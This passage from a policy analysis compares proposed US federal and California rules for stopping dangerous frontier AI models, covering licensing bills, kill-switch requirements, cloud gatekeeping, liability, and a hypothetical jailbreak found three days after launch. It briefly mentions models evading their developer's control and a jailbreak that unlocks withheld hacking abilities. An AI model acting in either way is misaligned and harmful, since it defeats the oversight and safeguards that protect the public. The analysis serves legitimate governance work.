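| When the government decides | When it finds a danger; no approval needed before release | Before release, which needs approval | Before internal or external use, with emergency orders at other times |
| Test for blocking | Danger, but no binding federal safety standards | Whether the model qualifies for approval | Government safety standards, and whether the release seems unacceptably dangerous |

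A licence such as MONITOR's keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so a slow regulator delays every launch. Under FRONTIER, officials have to act to stop a model, so delays let dangerous models through. In a review of another federal testing plan, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said that such a check is effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with new releases. It added that with only about five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

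Supporters of private verification reply that competition will help verifiers keep up. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The industry group NetChoice objected to compulsory audits in an earlier draft of FRONTIER because they could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside developers, where they would see even more trade secrets, but they would answer to the government rather than to a private firm with other clients.

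The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic released a new version of Fable about every 11 weeks between June and November 2026, and at that pace it would release about seven more in 18 months.

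All three bills would probably give developers broader grounds for appeal than Anthropic had in June. Courts can normally review a federal agency's final order and strike it down if it is arbitrary. The export-control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from this kind of review, so a company challenging an order like the one against Fable 5 has to make narrower arguments, for example that Commerce exceeded its authority. Unless Congress copied the exemption into the new law, a developer could also argue that the evidence for the order was too weak. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise "due process".

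None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from the summer. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which FRONTIER grew, would have blocked state rules on AI model development for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of this override. In July, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a version of FRONTIER with a narrower override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted an override too.

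The best argument for a federal override of state laws is that one state could otherwise halt a model that the federal regulator had cleared, and developers might have to satisfy dozens of authorities. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies replied that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Their reply is persuasive while Congress has passed nothing, but less so once a federal regulator has tested a model and found it safe.

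The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Read literally, the requirement to keep this ability would be impossible to meet for models with published weights and for copies on classified networks that the developer can't reach.

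The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce any unfinished bill again.

### Anthropic's plan and its critics

On June 10, two days before Commerce ordered Fable 5 offline, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted the government to go beyond its new executive order and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions trying to keep up with AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello.

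Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would give the government a narrower power to block models. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws.

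In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. The June dispute supports this reading. If Anthropic was right that Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, Commerce could not have met the draft's test, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. That might have been the right result in June, but an official who suspects a serious danger on the third day will seldom be able to show that 50 deaths are imminent.

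Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI developers, and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the White House adviser, called this plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control.

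Sacks' charge is strongest on fixed costs. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is less than 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $65 billion and 5% for one that earns $100 million. A small developer may also fear that a verifier will be unfamiliar with its methods, or that officials will listen mainly to the companies they meet every week. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did by applying its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a company that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

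Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge. The 60-to-90-day wait would slow the leading developers most, because they have the strongest models to use in their research. The October draft fits it better, since developers would choose and pay their evaluators and the government would have little room to act against them. A law that let the regulator assign evaluators, and funded them through a fee based on revenue, would address much of Sacks' objection.

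### California's November proposals

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024 and revived the idea in September 2026, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His administration's recommendations followed on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

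- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers would need verified plans for shutting a model down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

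These powers would go well beyond SB 53, which can't keep a model off the market. They would also matter outside California, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters in the state. A developer could respond to a shutdown order by blocking only Californian users, but it might have as much trouble identifying them as Anthropic had identifying foreign nationals.

According to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, Newsom expected the legislature to pass the resulting laws within a few months and planned an executive order so agencies could start preparing. He leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.

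California lawmakers introduced the first bills on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports AB 1, which builds on SB 53, and the more aggressive SB 27. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and delay the use of new models for AI research. The government could eventually limit how capable models become. Mowshowitz concedes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he would have been too worried about poor implementation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* warned that the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of the new proposals if Congress took the act up again.

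### Keeping the review voluntary

Speed and secrecy are the best arguments for keeping the federal review voluntary. Officials can change a classified threshold as soon as models improve, without waiting for Congress or a public rulemaking. They can discuss a flaw with a developer before attackers hear of it. The process also went more smoothly for Astra than for GPT-5.6.

Critics doubt that companies would keep voluntary commitments once they became expensive. ARI and its allies wrote that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". If a developer agreed to a delay, its customers would have no order to challenge in court. Officials could also favour a friendly company by finishing its review sooner, and its competitors might never know.

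The approach is also becoming less voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They describe MONITOR's licence as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. If so, Congress could keep most of the review's substance and add published criteria and a right of appeal.

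### Cloud platforms as gatekeepers

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The providers would protect the models they host, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing and sometimes cut off those who broke the rules. They would not normally have to read a customer's data, because billing and usage records already contain much of the necessary information.

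The proposal suits large training runs, which are hard to hide. Training a model with 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for just over three months, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. The proposal works less well against misuse of a finished model, because an attacker may need only one eight-chip server, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent those too. But when someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the cloud provider is the only company that can stop them.

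Governments have adopted little of this so far. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American clouds verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. A year later President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a covered model and to have the ability to shut down their work. SB 53 dropped these duties. The November 2026 rule on chips that serve Chinese companies comes closest to the original idea, but it covers only part of the market and is based on the customer's identity rather than its activity.

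Conflicts of interest are a serious objection to giving cloud platforms a larger role. Google would be checking both Gemini and its competitors. A platform could lose money by reporting a fault in a model whose developer it has invested in, or gain by exaggerating a fault in a competitor's model. Amazon reported Fable 5 despite owning a large stake in its developer, so a financial interest doesn't always prevent a platform from reporting. But that report did a lot of damage even though the developer and outside experts considered it exaggerated.

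The conflict of interest matters more when a task requires more judgement. Recording who rented 30,000 chips requires little, and an auditor can check the record later, but deciding whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a competitor's model requires a great deal. It therefore seems reasonable to make cloud providers identify large customers and report suspected dangers, while leaving decisions about a model to a body that doesn't sell models. A cloud provider should still be able to suspend an account that is being used in an ongoing attack, as any host can.

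### Contracts, insurance and liability

One advantage of liability is that nobody needs permission to launch a model. The developer knows more about its model than any official and, if it has to pay for the harm, has a reason to find problems early. Insurers can add to this pressure by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. The SAFE AI Act would apply part of this approach by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties real consequences, but that lawmakers still have to turn the principle into a workable standard.

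Liability deters less when a developer can't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm in a year, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $200 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. This would make developers pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe, but only if such an accident happened first and reached a court.

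Insurance doesn't yet fill the gap. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. A month earlier, it reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that would have justified blocking a model under Anthropic's October draft.

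Contracts leave out anyone who never signed one, such as a hospital whose systems someone else's AI agent attacks. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will let individuals claim for injury or property damage from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, and doesn't cover a company's lost business.

### A safeguard failure on the third day

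Suppose a security firm finds a prompt, three days after a launch, that gives any user the hacking abilities the developer meant to withhold. If the developer agrees the problem is serious, it can withdraw the model within hours under any of these arrangements. The arrangements differ when the developer thinks the firm is wrong and keeps selling the model.

| Arrangement | Who would act | How fast | On what evidence | Who could appeal |
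|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory regulator | Commerce Secretary | Hours or days with evaluators already inside; longer with outside verifiers | Tests, judged against a standard in the law | Developer, in court; perhaps customers |
| Voluntary review | Officials, by request; Commerce, by letter, if the developer refuses | About a day, as in June | Whatever convinces officials, possibly in secret | Nobody, if the developer agrees; otherwise developer or customers, on narrow grounds |
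| Cloud gatekeepers | Each platform, for its own service | Hours | The platform's own tests and logs | Developer and customers, mostly under their contracts |
| Contracts and liability | Customers, by stopping their own use; later, courts and insurers | Hours for one customer; months or years for a court | What each customer believes, then what a court accepts | The losing side in a lawsuit |

The voluntary arrangement works quickly only because Commerce can fall back on export controls. Without them, officials could only repeat their request. Cloud platforms could act just as quickly, but they might disagree, and customers could still buy directly from the developer. Leaving the matter to contracts would protect a cautious bank, which could stop using the model, but not the companies attackers targeted.

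Among the regulators, the one under the SAFE AI Act would probably be fastest, because its evaluators would already have tested the model and its safeguards. The regulator under Anthropic's October draft would be slower. If an outside evaluator took four days to assess the jailbreak and then used the full 72 hours allowed for reporting an imminent risk, Commerce would learn of it on the tenth day after launch.

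The security firm may also be wrong, as Anthropic believes Amazon was. If the government can suspend a model quickly, it also needs a quick way to correct mistakes, which the June order lacked. Federal courts handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue on limited evidence but which normally expire after 14 days. A statute could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for a week on preliminary evidence, then require the department to persuade a judge before extending the suspension. Under that rule, Fable 5 would have returned after seven days unless Commerce had persuaded a judge, and a dangerous model would still have gone offline on the third day.

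For an open-weight model, an emergency order on the third day would come too late. Of the three federal bills, only MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would have the government decide before the weights were public.
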